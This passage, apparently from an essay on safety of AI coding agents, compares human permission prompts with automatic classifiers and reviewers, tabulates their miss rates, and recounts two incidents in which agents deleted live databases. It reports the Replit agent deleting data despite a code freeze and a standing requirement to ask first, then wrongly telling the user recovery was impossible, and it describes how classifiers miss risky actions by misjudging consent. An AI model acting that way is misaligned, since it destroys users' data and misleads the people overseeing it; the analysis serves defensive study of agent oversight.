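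Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's automatic classifier, which judges each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

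These people would have added almost no protection as a second check after the classifier. The classifier alone missed 11.0% of the 1,053 commands. They refused only six of the commands it missed, so the two together would have missed 110, or 10.4%.

The testers weren't working on their own code, and people may guard a database less closely when they have no stake in it. Anthropic published the result to justify making the classifier the default. The company also reports on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode and a model did the grading.

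OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 run without review inside a sandbox, an enclosed workspace with limited permissions. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. In tests, it correctly refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. If it does as well on real cases, and if all seven refusals were right, about 75 such actions get through per million actions. Most of them would be repairable, but an agent that has to survive a million steps must avoid every one that isn't.

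How often a checker misses harmful actions depends heavily on the test:

| Checker | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% |
| Claude Code's classifier | the same commands | 11% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% |
| Claude Code's classifier | requests written to be ambiguous | 81% |
| Codex's reviewer | artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |

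Anthropic's engineers examined misses behind the 17% and found that in most of them the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

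The 81% comes from an independent test that BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes. Its 128 scenarios varied how precisely the user had stated the request and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent attempted 253 actions, and 115 of the 142 risky ones went ahead. This was partly due to the system's design, which sent only 160 of the actions to the classifier. The classifier still missed 70% of the risky actions it checked. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and the test used an earlier version than the one in Anthropic's experiment. The result still fits the warning in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it knows too little about the environment.

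### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes first (SFist, 2025). The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 July.

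It is unclear what the agent wrongly believed. It later wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty, and it seems to have mistaken the empty results for a fault it had to repair. But a language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, and according to Fortune (2025), the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which he then did himself. The agent could have asked before deleting the data, and its instructions required it to, but nobody approved the deletion.

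Deleting the database was therefore not a trap, though it would have become one if Lemkin had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the incident should never have been possible. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

The second case did more damage. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the request that deleted it, sent to the cloud provider Railway, also erased the backups, and that PocketOS's service was down for 30 hours. The company had no easy way to recover the data and began rebuilding what it could by hand.

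The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes, and apparently expected the deletion to affect only that copy. Anthropic's engineers list this kind of error, mistaking a shared resource for one used only by a test, among four reasons for dangerous actions. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent's access token also worked on the live system, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. The agent could have asked the developer before sending the request. Railway's interface carried out the deletion on a single call, without requiring anyone to confirm it.

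Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed these arrangements more than the model. He has a good case, because with a separate backup or a narrower token, the same false belief would have led to a recoverable mistake.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *"Shall We Approve?"*, apply a similar idea to individual commands. Their system, Caper, first runs each command on a copy of the workspace and shows a separate reviewer what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. In one benchmark, harmful outcomes occurred in 6.7% of cases, compared with at least 14.8% with six existing systems. In another, where the harm was hidden inside tools that the command called, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper gives the agent the resets that episodic learning assumes, but only for what the copy contains. Restoring a workspace can't undo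 a request to an outside provider, like the one that erased PocketOS's data.

### Assumptions that fail in these systems

Kosoy's delegation test needs an explicit list of hypotheses, which a language model doesn't have. Its beliefs about what an access token can reach are spread across billions of parameters, and nobody can read off how much weight it gives to "this token also works on the live system". Developers therefore can't run the test on a language model or check whether the true environment is among the possibilities it considers. The nearest practical substitute is the agent's uncertainty about its next action, which failed to react to the coin.

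Plaut and colleagues' scheme instead needs a measure of distance between states, which is hard to find. In CoinRun, a level with a misplaced coin was not far from an ordinary one in either the pixels or the agent's internal representation. Coding agents face the same difficulty. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of how agents overstep harmless requests, includes a casual request to clean up a directory of five files. Two of them, one called scratch.tmp, are junk, and the agent should delete only those. A third, .env.old, is a backup of passwords and keys. Its name and age are much like those of the junk files, so deleting it would count as familiar under a simple measure of similarity. A useful measure would have to reflect what people would lose with each file, which the agent doesn't know.

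The proofs also assume that the agent sees the whole state, but the PocketOS agent evidently didn't know where the backups were or what its token gave it access to. This is an example of the case described earlier, in which an agent is mistaken about its state.

The theorems' assumptions about the advisor fail less obviously. They require the advisor's behavior to depend on the current state (or on the history, for Cohen and Hutter) in a way that the agent's models can capture. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 requests. This fatigue could in principle be part of the history, but designers can't assume the advisor will always be equally careful, and an agent that asks more often to be safer makes each answer less reliable.

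Sanity in Kosoy's sense concerns the actions people would take themselves, so these figures don't show that users are insane. A permission request tests whether users will stop an action the agent has already chosen. Lemkin would surely not have deleted his own database during a code freeze, and a tester who clicks "approve" on a dangerous command might never have typed it. Under true delegation, the agent would ask the user what to do next without proposing an action. The developers' figures on approvals don't measure how often users would then make a fatal mistake. Delegation would also take far more of the user's time, which people bought the agent to save.
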